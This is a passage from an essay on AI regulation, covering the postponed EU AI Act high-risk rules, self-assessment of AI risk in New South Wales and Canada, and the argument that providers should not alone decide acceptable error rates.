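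Neither duty applies yet to the listed high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit and welfare. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for these uses by 16 months. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that providers are supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (November 2026) invites comments until January 2027 on the form that deployers will use.

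Other governments also let institutions judge their own systems. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, describes a framework in New South Wales under which staff assess their own agency's AI project and rate its residual risk. The rating determines whether the project goes ahead as it is, is changed, is stopped or goes to reviewers. Canadian departments assess their own systems too. Fry argues that rankings of risks always contain a judgement about whose interests matter most and tend to leave out marginalised people. An agency that wants its project to go ahead has a reason to rate the risk as low, even if its staff are honest.

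A provider's judgement has some value, since it knows its system best and a regulator couldn't test every product from scratch. But knowing how often a tool fails doesn't qualify anyone to decide how many failures other people should accept. Regulators could have providers measure the errors and an independent body set the limits. A Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers offers a partial model for those limits. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the method rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right separately and doesn't average across rights, so a low risk to one right can't hide a high risk to another. It would need to treat groups the same way, so that a low risk to one group can't hide a high risk to another.

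Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act already overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mostly bought time. Her concern about the burden on companies is compatible with the concern about who judges the risk, because a law can require a lot of paperwork and still let a system's seller decide how much bias is acceptable.
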